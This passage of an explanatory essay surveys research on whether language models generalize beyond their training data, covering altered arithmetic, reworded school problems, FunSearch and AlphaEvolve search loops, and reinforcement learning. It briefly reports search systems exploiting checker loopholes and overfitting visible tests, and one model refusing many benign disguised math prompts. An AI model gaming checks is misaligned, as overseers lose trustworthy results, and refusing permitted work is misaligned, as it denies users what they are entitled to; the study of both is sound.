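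A network can also extrapolate better when its architecture performs the non-linear step. To find the shortest route to a town, a program can take each neighbouring town, add its distance from the start to the length of the connecting road, and keep the smallest total. If two neighbours are 3 and 5 kilometres from the start, and the roads from them are 4 and 1 kilometres long, the totals are 7 and 6, so the shortest route is 6 kilometres. The additions are linear operations, which a network can extrapolate, but choosing the minimum is not. When Xu and colleagues built the minimum into a network, it predicted well on maps with sizes, layouts and road lengths that were not in its training data. Networks that summed the values from neighbouring towns instead did much worse.

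These results show that neural networks can apply a rule outside their training range, so step 1 is not true of all networks. But Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their successes depended on knowledge of the task or on trying many designs. The theorem also has little direct bearing on language models, because they read a number as a list of tokens, so a thirty-digit number is a longer list and not a larger input. If the model writes out a sum column by column, each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes only 200 cases, all of which can occur in sums of four-digit numbers.

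The longer sum differs in the number of steps and the need to keep track of them. A model that gets each column right 99% of the time will get all thirty columns right about 74% of the time. At 99.9% per column, that rises to about 97%. A model can therefore have learned the rule and still often fail on long sums, which makes accuracy alone hard to interpret.

### Arithmetic in other bases

One way to test whether a network has learned a rule is to change a convention the rule depends on. In base 9, a column carries when its total reaches nine instead of ten. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10. In base 9, the right-hand column, 7 + 2, makes nine, which gives 0 and a carry of 1. The next column, 2 + 6 + 1, also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Someone who understands column addition needs to change only the number at which columns carry.

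Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, included these sums among 11 familiar tasks that they altered in this way. They gave four models 1,000 two-digit sums in each of five bases. They also asked the models for the number that follows a given one, to check that they had understood the base. The strongest was GPT-4, which got these shares of the sums right when prompted to think step by step:

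| Test | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Four-digit sums | 24.0% | 14.6% | 83.4% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Two-digit sums, with 16 worked examples in the prompt | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 named the next number correctly 90% of the time in base 9, so misunderstanding the instruction explains only part of the drop. On two-digit sums, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rare. This suggests that how often a convention appears in the training text matters more than how much it resembles the usual one.

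Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on two-digit base-9 addition by about 50 percentage points, though they covered only about 0.3% of the 5,184 possible sums. Storing those answers cannot explain the gain, so the examples must have given GPT-4 a procedure or brought out one it already had. GPT-4 still applied that procedure less reliably than the familiar one.

Some other changes reduced accuracy more. When told that a language otherwise identical to Python counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, GPT-4 predicted a program's result correctly 24.8% of the time, down from 73.5%. When the knights and bishops in chess swapped starting places, its accuracy at judging whether openings were legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though it always correctly stated where the swapped pieces stood. Wu and colleagues suspect that people could adapt to such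 changes given enough time, but did not test this.

These models date from early 2023. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) points out that the change to base 9 is stated openly, so the model does not have to infer it. The paper compares such changes with problems in which the model must first infer an unstated quantity. For example, in the easier kind of problem, the model is told that Ana bought 15 apples at $2 each and asked what she would have paid at $3 each. In the harder kind, it is told only that she paid $30 at $2 each, so it must work out the number of apples before it can answer $45.

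GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved 93.1% of school problems with explicitly stated changes and 68.6% of the harder kind. Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights, solved 95.1% and 82.2%. So by then models could usually handle a changed condition in a familiar type of problem. The harder problems require what Zahavy's classification calls abduction, but they also have more steps, so the gap may partly reflect ordinary difficulty.

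### Reworded school problems

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was higher than typical accuracy on the variants. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 79.1% for the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, but only from 95.0% to 94.9% for GPT-4o.

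Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such details reduced accuracy from more than 92% to 63.1% for GPT-4o and 77.4% for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models try to copy the reasoning steps in their training data. However, a pupil might make the same mistake, because school problems seldom include unnecessary numbers.

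*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) retested 20 of the open models on the variants with new names and numbers, using a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The paper also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original questions, although the 2024 study had reported no significant increase in the range. When models wrote a program to do the arithmetic, the effect of larger numbers disappeared.

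A non-significant result doesn't show that a model did equally well on both sets. With 100 original questions, an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of about three points, so the test could easily miss a small drop. Even so, the claim that language models in general lack reasoning needs stronger evidence than these results. Długosz and colleagues identified two models whose drop they could explain only by patterns copied from training data. Some of the others seemed to have trouble with large numbers or with tracking which value belonged to which object.

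Small models still do worse on the variants. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights got 52.9% right. Training on worked solutions raised this to 70.7%, and training focused on how the quantities in a problem are related raised it to 79.6%. Larger models are less easily distracted than they were. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) describes a test that altered the same 100 questions in seven ways, each at several strengths. Only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when distractions were added. Changes of wording and format had largely minor effects on the stronger models.

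Researchers need harder problems to test the strongest models of 2026. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) takes problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and disguises each in 13 ways without changing its numbers or logic. For example, it reverses the order of the words, writes the text in a zigzag grid or mixes in the words of another problem. The prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely coped, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer many of the prompts. The worst-affected of the five open models lost 54% of its accuracy on average.

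This result shows that the strongest models can follow an unusual decoding rule, given in the prompt, over hundreds of characters. It is weaker evidence that they can solve unfamiliar problems, because the competition papers were public before these models were released, and a model that decodes the text may recognize the original problem.

### Longer problems

Longer problems test whether a model can keep applying a rule. Mirzadeh and colleagues lengthened their school math problems by adding clauses. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 lowers it to $18.

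GPT-4o-mini scored 91.7% with no extra clause, 81.1% with one and 72.4% with two. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, scored 82.1%, 64.8% and 44.8%. In many models the losses grew with each added clause, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of pattern matching. A model that applied the right rules but made mistakes at a steady rate would lose about the same proportion of its score with each clause. GPT-4o-mini's results are consistent with this, since it lost 12% of its score and then 11%. Phi-3.5-mini lost 21% and then 31%, but the second clause may simply have been harder than the first. Neither result is enough to determine what the model had learned. The early reasoning model o1-preview scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0%, so the extra clauses made little difference.

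Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 new problems with one extra clause. The model improved a little on other problems of that length but got worse on problems with two extra clauses. However, this was one small model, and training on a single length gave it no examples of how to extend a method to longer problems.

Golikov and colleagues tested a different kind of length in 2026 by asking models to solve several unrelated competition problems in a single answer. They scored only the last problem, which was no harder than it would have been alone. Open models with 7 to 120 billion weights did worse as the number of earlier problems increased, while the commercial models were less affected. Golikov and colleagues attribute the loss to the model's own earlier working, which draws attention away from the current problem. A model could have this difficulty keeping track of long work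 even if it knew every rule the problem required.

### Tracing skills to training data

Another approach asks which training examples a skill depends on. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) covers models that connect pictures with text. Developers call a model's performance "zero-shot" if it does a task without any examples made for that task, such as recognizing a breed of dog from the breed's name. The researchers estimated how often each concept appeared in collections of captioned images, the largest with about 400 million, and compared these counts with the models' performance on 17 image classification datasets. They found that performance depended on frequency and that steady improvement required exponentially more examples. For instance, if each tenfold increase added five percentage points of accuracy, going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a breed would help as much as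 going from 100,000 to a million.

This is good evidence that apparent generalization can depend on how common something was in training. But it concerns recognition, and the appearance of an unseen breed can't be worked out from a rule the way a sum can.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) examined which training documents influence a language model's answers. When the model reasoned, it drew more on documents that demonstrated a procedure than on documents that contained the answer. The finding suggests, for example, that when a model finds the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8), pages that work out other slopes matter more than a page that gives the answer, 3.

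This fits Chollet's picture of a store of programs, because the procedure still comes from the training text. It is evidence against a cruder version of step 1, in which a model mainly looks up answers or averages them. A direct test would be to remove the pages that show a procedure, retrain the model, and compare its loss with that of a model retrained after removing the same number of other pages. Few groups can afford this for a large model.

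### Separating a rule from familiarity

A lower score on an altered task shows that a model relies on familiar conditions, but the model may still have learned the rule. Suppose one model knows how to add in base 9 but slips into base 10 on 60% of its attempts, whatever the sum. Another has no procedure and has stored the answers to 40% of the sums. Both score about 40%. If researchers ask for each sum twenty times, the first model will get nearly every sum right at least once, while the second will get the same 40% right every time. Wrong answers can also help identify the method, since a model that answers 89 to 27 + 62 has probably added in base 10.

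A high score is also ambiguous, because the altered task may have been in the training text. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know how rare their conditions were, and base 9 appears in textbooks. For some tasks, counting the possible problems can rule out stored answers without access to the data. There are about 8 × 10^19 ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. If every one of the 30 trillion tokens in a typical training collection were a different sum of two such numbers, it would still contain fewer than one in two million of them. A model that gets randomly chosen sums of this length right must be using some procedure. The test doesn't show whether the model learned the procedure from examples or from a written explanation.

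To test whether a network applies a learned rule outside its training range, researchers need to know everything in its training set. They could train a network on sums in bases 5 to 8 and 10 to 12, with a marker before each sum to show its base, and make some bases a thousand times rarer than others. They would then test it on base 9, which it had never seen, excluding sums such as 12 + 34, which is 46 in both base 9 and base 10. A second network trained only on base 9 would show whether that base is harder to learn. If the first network did as well in base 9 as in the neighbouring bases, it would have learned addition with the base as a variable. If its accuracy fell steadily as a base became rarer and was close to zero in base 9, its skill would depend on examples of each base.

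A network might also fail at first and then succeed after relatively few base-9 sums, as some of Zeng and colleagues' networks did with zero. This would mean that the network had already learned most of the rule and needed the sums only for the last part, much as GPT-4 may have needed its 16 worked examples.

Experiments in which researchers know the training data suggest that a network's ability to apply rules outside its training range depends on how varied that data is. In *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), researchers trained transformers and recurrent networks, an older design, on artificial number problems and sequences, and found that diverse training data were essential for success outside the training distribution. Xu and colleagues similarly require that training examples cover every direction. Diversity may also explain why networks in *Extrapolation by Association* could add longer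 numbers after training on a related task at greater length.

For language models, this makes the breadth of the training text as important as its size. A developer could test whether a full-sized model can work out a convention it has never seen by filtering one, such as base 9, out of the text before training. The filter would have to remove explanations as well as sums. Otherwise, if the model later succeeded, it would again be unclear whether it had worked out the convention or learned it from the text.

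## What search with a checker adds to a fixed model

Most of the tests so far took a model's first answer as final. In search, the model proposes many answers, a checker scores them automatically, and a program puts some of the best into a new prompt for the model to improve on. The program repeats this until the score stops rising or the budget runs out.

The weights stay fixed, but the prompt changes. Code that the model would almost never write in reply to the original question may become fairly likely once the prompt contains similar code.

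### A solution with ten steps

If a solution needs ten steps and the model proposes the right one a tenth of the time at each step, it gets all ten right in a single attempt with probability (1/10)^10, or one in ten billion.

If a checker can test each step separately, the surrounding program can sample first steps from the model until one passes, which takes ten proposals on average. It then adds that step to the prompt and samples the second step the same way. Completing all ten steps takes 100 proposals on average.

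If the checker can test only the finished solution, the program needs ten billion complete attempts on average, or 100 billion proposed steps. Showing the model its earlier attempts helps little, because the checker marked them all wrong, including any that had nine steps right. A checker that can also test the solution at the halfway point reduces the average to a million proposed steps, since each half takes 100,000 attempts of five steps.

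The saving depends on the checker being right. If it passes 1% of wrong steps, about 8% of the steps it accepts are wrong, and the chance that all ten steps are correct is only about 42%. The saving also depends on how often the model proposes the right step. If one of the ten right steps comes up only once in a million proposals, the average number of proposals needed rises from 100 to about a million. A language model gives every token some probability, so a step is seldom impossible, but it can be too rare to find in any realistic number of proposals.

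### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, applied such a loop to open problems in mathematics. Their system, FunSearch, used a Google model that was trained on code and not trained further on the problems.

One problem concerned cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to all zeros. Lists are added position by position, starting again from 0 after 2. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but including 22 would break the rule, because 00 + 11 + 22 gives 00. Mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to n = 6. For n = 8, the best known cap set had 496 lists.

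The researchers wrote a fixed routine that goes through all 6,561 lists of eight digits in ranked order and keeps each list that doesn't break the rule. The model wrote only the function that ranked the lists, and the score was the number of lists kept. The first function ranked all lists equally. With that function, the routine keeps 2^8 = 256 lists if it takes them in counting order.

Each prompt contained two earlier functions, labelled as versions 0 and 1 with the lower-scoring one first, followed by the header of a version 2 for the model to write. The program kept several populations of functions and regularly replaced the worst half of the populations with copies of good functions from the others, so that one early success did not crowd out everything else. After about a million samples in total, FunSearch had a function that produced a cap set of 512 lists.

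The new set is about 3% larger than the old record of 496, which earlier researchers had reached by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. Nobody had given FunSearch that method. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues call some of the new set's properties "strikingly similar" to those of the Hill cap, a construction that gives the best possible set for n = 6.

They also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow with n. The largest set has roughly C^n lists, and mathematicians knew that C was between 2.2180 and 2.756. FunSearch first raised the lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then read its code, noticed a symmetry among the positions and limited the next searches to sets with that symmetry, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four fifths of the gain came after people had understood the first result. The total gain was the largest in 20 years and closed about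 0.4% of the gap between the bounds.

A second problem was to pack items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it. Starting from this rule, FunSearch found variants that use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. It developed its rule on problems the same size as those in the smallest of four standard test sets. On the largest set, the new rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the standard rule. The search produces a program, which can work well outside the range of sizes used in the search, even though many neural networks fail at such extrapolation.

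### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) edits whole files of code using stronger models than FunSearch did, from Google's Gemini family, and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. Its best-known result came from a search for a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with fewer multiplications of single numbers. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes 7 instead of 8, and applying it recursively to 4 × 4 matrices takes 49.

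The system started from a standard numerical method for finding multiplication schemes, which the model then rewrote. Each version was scored on the fewest multiplications it reached and the share of its random starts that reached that number. A version that reached 49 more reliably could therefore score higher without setting a record, so partial progress counted. After 15 successive changes, the method found a scheme with 48 multiplications. The saving grows when the scheme is applied to blocks within blocks, reaching about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

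The 48 multiplications use complex numbers, and multiplying two complex numbers takes three real multiplications. Davis (2025), in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, pointed out that real matrices might therefore need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications. In the same month, Dumas (2025) published *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, which uses a symmetry of the complex scheme to convert it into one that uses only fractions.

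Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the gains were small. For example, in 11 dimensions it placed 593 equal spheres around a central one, all touching it, when the record was 592. The proven upper limit is 868, so Davis calculates that this closed 0.36% of the gap between the old record and the limit. He also notes that mathematicians have sometimes been excited by smaller improvements.

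In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) then tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported its failures too. It rediscovered the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. One task was to build a small set of points, within a space of finitely many points, that contains a line in every direction. In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was identical to a published one, up to trivial changes, except in a three-dimensional part of the space, where the two were fairly similar. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve that publication, but the underlying model may have been trained on it or on related work.

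*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* concludes that AlphaEvolve excels at finding results that were already within reach of current mathematics, but that people had missed because finding the right combination of standard ideas takes so long. It says AlphaEvolve is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new insights. This is close to the argument for recombination, with the checker choosing among billions of pairs of ideas.

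*CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve's loop to software that computes on encrypted data.

### What the checker must be able to do

A checker has to be fast enough to run on every candidate. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to check each one because many machines can share the work. If each candidate instead needed a month-long laboratory experiment, testing a thousand in sequence would take 83 years. Novikov and colleagues therefore exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

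The checker must also measure what people want, because search will find candidates that score well for the wrong reason. Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that the checker tested a condition only at selected points, although the condition had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative, and the checker tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function (x − 0.05)² − 0.001 passes at all these points but equals −0.001 at x = 0.05.

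Even without such a loophole, a system can fit the test cases too closely. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of four systems. On programming contest problems, it compared the scores the systems could see with their scores on hidden tests. Two of the four overfitted on at least 30% of the problems.

Finally, the score has to rise as candidates get closer to a solution. Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders in which every cylinder touches every other. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better and faster than a count of touching pairs, which treats a pair that almost touches the same as a pair far apart.

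Romera-Paredes and colleagues left theorem proving out of FunSearch's scope for this reason. Software can check whether each line of a formal proof follows from the lines before it, but a valid line may not help complete the proof. In the ten-step example, such a checker would reject illegal steps without identifying the right ones. Zahavy's Einstein example is an extreme case of the same problem, because he thinks no score would have risen as Einstein came closer to general relativity.

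### Who deserves the credit?

Removing the loop is one way to measure its contribution. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time, instead of its best earlier programs, results on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem were clearly worse. *RHO* (2026) reports a similar gap for programs that control robots. A coding agent working alone succeeded in 30% of trials, while the program produced by repeated rounds of revision and selection succeeded in 70%. The lone agent had no turn limit but tended to stop early, so some of the gap may come from the loop running longer.

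*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate open-source system, with two simple methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, giving each an equal budget of $20 per problem. The first simple method sampled programs independently and kept the best, and it did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, whatever their scores, and did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six.

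Independent sampling worked here, unlike in the ten-step example, probably because many of the sampled programs are themselves search procedures, which adjust lists of numbers and keep the changes that raise the score. The step-by-step checking then happens inside the program that the model wrote. But $20 was not enough to match AlphaEvolve on the sphere problem. Both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402, while AlphaEvolve reached 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert advice.

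Pelleriti and colleagues found that much of what the loop does is routine. The most common edit was adjusting numerical settings, and about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. The researchers also took 15 programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers, using an ordinary optimization method with 24 evaluations per program. In 13 cases, the result was at least as good as the full run's best. Changes to a program's structure were rarer but more likely to improve the score.

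They also tested how much a breakthrough depended on luck. For 36 moments when a run had set a new best score, they gave a model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score. Much of the gain was therefore already available from what the loop had put in the prompt.

People also contribute a great deal. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound on one problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and all three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. When Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only that a construction of a certain size existed, it soon found much better ones than it had without the hint. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent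 many months finding the constraints and scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions, although Georgiev and colleagues put the usual preparation at up to a few hours per problem.

Step 3 of the four-step argument holds that search and reinforcement learning do not change the limits of interpolation. For this step, it matters little whether the model or the loop gets the credit, because laboratories use the two together. If the novelty comes from the loop, then search has changed what the system can do, and step 3 is false for problems with a good checker. If it comes from the model, which could have written the same program with very small probability, then step 1 is in doubt instead. A critic could still say that the results only interpolate between known techniques, but that objection depends on step 1's ambiguity between new outputs and new concepts.

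People's contribution matters more, because in all these cases they chose the problem, the space to search and the score. Much of AI research already has suitable scores. For example, AlphaEvolve used running time as the score when it sped up a matrix multiplication routine by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A new kind of network is harder to develop with this kind of search, because its first version might well score below transformers that engineers have tuned for years, and a search that kept only the highest scores would discard it.

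## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

Search does not change a model's weights, so finding a hard solution once does not make the model more likely to find a similar one later. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards updates the weights after each batch of attempts. Researchers disagree about whether this gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing ones more reliably, and step 3 of the four-step argument depends partly on the answer.

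The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the checker gives a reward of 1 to those that end in the right answer and 0 to the rest. GRPO, a common training method, then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem and gives attempt i the score

A_i = (r_i − m) / s,

where r_i is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these scores. The changed model then makes the next attempts.

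Because the checker checks only the final answer, a solution with faulty reasoning gets the full reward if its answer is correct. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### Counting attempts

Most of the evidence in this dispute uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

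pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05, the chance of at least one correct answer is 5% for one attempt, 40% for ten and 96% for 64. Since nobody knows p exactly, researchers sample n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate the share of all possible groups of k sampled answers that include at least one correct answer. For example, if one of 128 answers is correct, half of all groups of 64 contain it, so the estimated pass@64 is 50%. The score on a whole test is the average over its problems.

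Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its chance on one problem to 50% but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 25%, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts falls from 96% to 50%.

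### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare open models before and after reinforcement learning, sampling up to 1,024 answers to each problem. For mathematics, they tested base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, on six sets of problems ranging from school exercises to the 2024 AIME competition. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures, but the starting models for those had already received some training beyond the base model.

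The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them. On Minerva, one of the math problem sets, the largest Qwen base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves. These are the shares of problems it solved:

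| Model | Competition problems, 1 attempt | Competition problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the base and trained models are practically tied at 256 attempts, and the trained model is slightly ahead on MATH500, a set of 500 varied mathematics problems. The base model has a clear lead on the competition problems only after 450 steps, when it solves about 43 more of the 821 problems. It is therefore safer to conclude that the base model catches up with enough attempts than that it always wins, although longer training reduced the range of problems the trained model could solve.

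The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four others. On one batch of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its starting model solved all but one of those. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems. For 24 of the 25 that the base model had solved, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning.

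Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't add new ways of reasoning. Training on a stronger model's solutions did add abilities. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, outscored its base model at every number of attempts k. The smaller network could therefore hold more ability than it had gained from training on its own attempts. They suspect that reinforcement learning is limited by weak exploration, because most attempts stay close to what the base model already tends to write, and they suggest letting models act and receive feedback over several turns.

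### Better answers or better formatting?

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside the network for what reinforcement learning had changed. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something recognizable, such as the start of a new paragraph. They trained one dictionary on the base model and all its later versions together, so that each feature would have the same meaning in every version.

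In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, short training substantially changed only about ten features. The ones it strengthened mostly concerned layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around formulas. When Du and colleagues added these features to the base model by hand, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. These figures count only answers in the required format. When the researchers counted correct answers in any format, adding the features raised accuracy only from 27.5% to 33.3%, and training raised it to 30.8%. Most of the gain from training therefore came from writing answers in the required format.

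They then took a related mathematics model and found 29 school problems that it got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When the base model tried each problem 64 times, it solved all 29 at least once. On average, 23.5% of its attempts were correct, so these problems were already well within its reach, and the result is little evidence about harder ones.

Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, the general-purpose 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy, counting answers in any format, rose from 0.300 at the start to 0.408. The other reported figures suggest that the test had 120 problems, so the model would have solved 13 more, a gain small enough that chance could explain some of it.

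Adding worked examples to the prompt is another way to test what the base model could already do. On the school problems, the examples raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with training. On the harder MATH500 problems, they raised its accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%. Training therefore improved accuracy only slightly more than worked examples did on the school problems, but considerably more on MATH500.

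### Can training reach an answer with zero probability?

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for the result that Yue and colleagues observed in particular models. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer and penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself. They define a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer a nonzero probability. They argue that this training cannot create a capability because it multiplies each probability the frozen copy assigns by some factor, which leaves a probability of zero at zero.

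The multiplication is correct, but a language model almost never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Its last layer gives each token i a score z_i and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

P(i) = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

A language model computes token probabilities using exponentials, which are always positive for finite scores. A token whose score is 30 below that of the most probable token still gets a probability of up to about 1 in 10 trillion. By Lv and colleagues' definition, even a network with random weights is therefore capable of writing out a proof of Fermat's last theorem. True zeros appear mainly when a program discards unlikely tokens before sampling. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the program dropped the least probable tokens, which together made up about 5% of the probability at each step.

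The penalty for moving away from the frozen copy limits training only loosely. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the penalty has weight β, the best possible model multiplies the frozen copy's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), which is about 485 million for β = 0.05. Many experiments with verifiable rewards, including the main ones by Yue and colleagues, drop the penalty, and the theory then sets no limit.

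A model's ability to solve a problem matters only if it finds a correct answer within a practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues accept this, noting that with an astronomically large k, even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution. In the earlier example of a ten-step solution, a model that gets each step right a tenth of the time succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the chance of getting each step right to 0.8, the chance of solving the whole problem rises to 0.8^10, or about 0.11. The trained model then has a better than even chance of success within seven attempts, while the untrained model would need about 7 billion.

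Improving each step can amount to a new ability at the level of the whole solution, although a critic can call it sharpening because the untrained model already proposed each right step one time in ten. The base models in Yue and colleagues' tests could catch up only because the problems there were much easier than this. To have an even chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts, a model must succeed on about 0.27% of attempts, which for a solution with ten equally hard steps means getting each step right about 55% of the time. Their comparison therefore shows how training affects problems the base model can solve within a few hundred attempts, but not problems that would take it far more.

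### Training on pairs, testing on longer chains

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, made up their own problems of this kind, using 25 functions that transform strings of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. For example, one function removes repeated neighbouring letters, so that "aab" becomes "ab", and another adds a string's mirror image, so that "ab" becomes "abba". A Llama model with 8 billion weights first learned what each function does. The researchers then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict the result of applying two functions in sequence. They tested it on combinations of functions that it had not been trained on in this second stage.

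The model trained on pairs of functions improved from 5% to about 30% accuracy on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, though it had never trained on chains that long. A copy that practised only single functions in the second stage reached about 90% on those but stayed near zero on chains of three or more. On chains of five, the pair-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024, whereas Yue and colleagues' models had lost their advantage with many attempts. On single functions and pairs, where the starting model was already fairly good, the lead shrank with more attempts.

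This is the best evidence that the training can put new problems within a model's reach. It also counts against Chollet's theory, since the model learned to assemble known functions in longer chains without searching when it answered. Practice on string functions also improved results on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned its basic arithmetic, and then practised only on string functions, solved 35% of puzzles with three numbers, compared with about 17% without that practice.

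But the problems named the functions and their order, so the model only had to follow instructions. Someone solving an open problem has to find the functions and their order, which is harder.

### Larger models and harder problems

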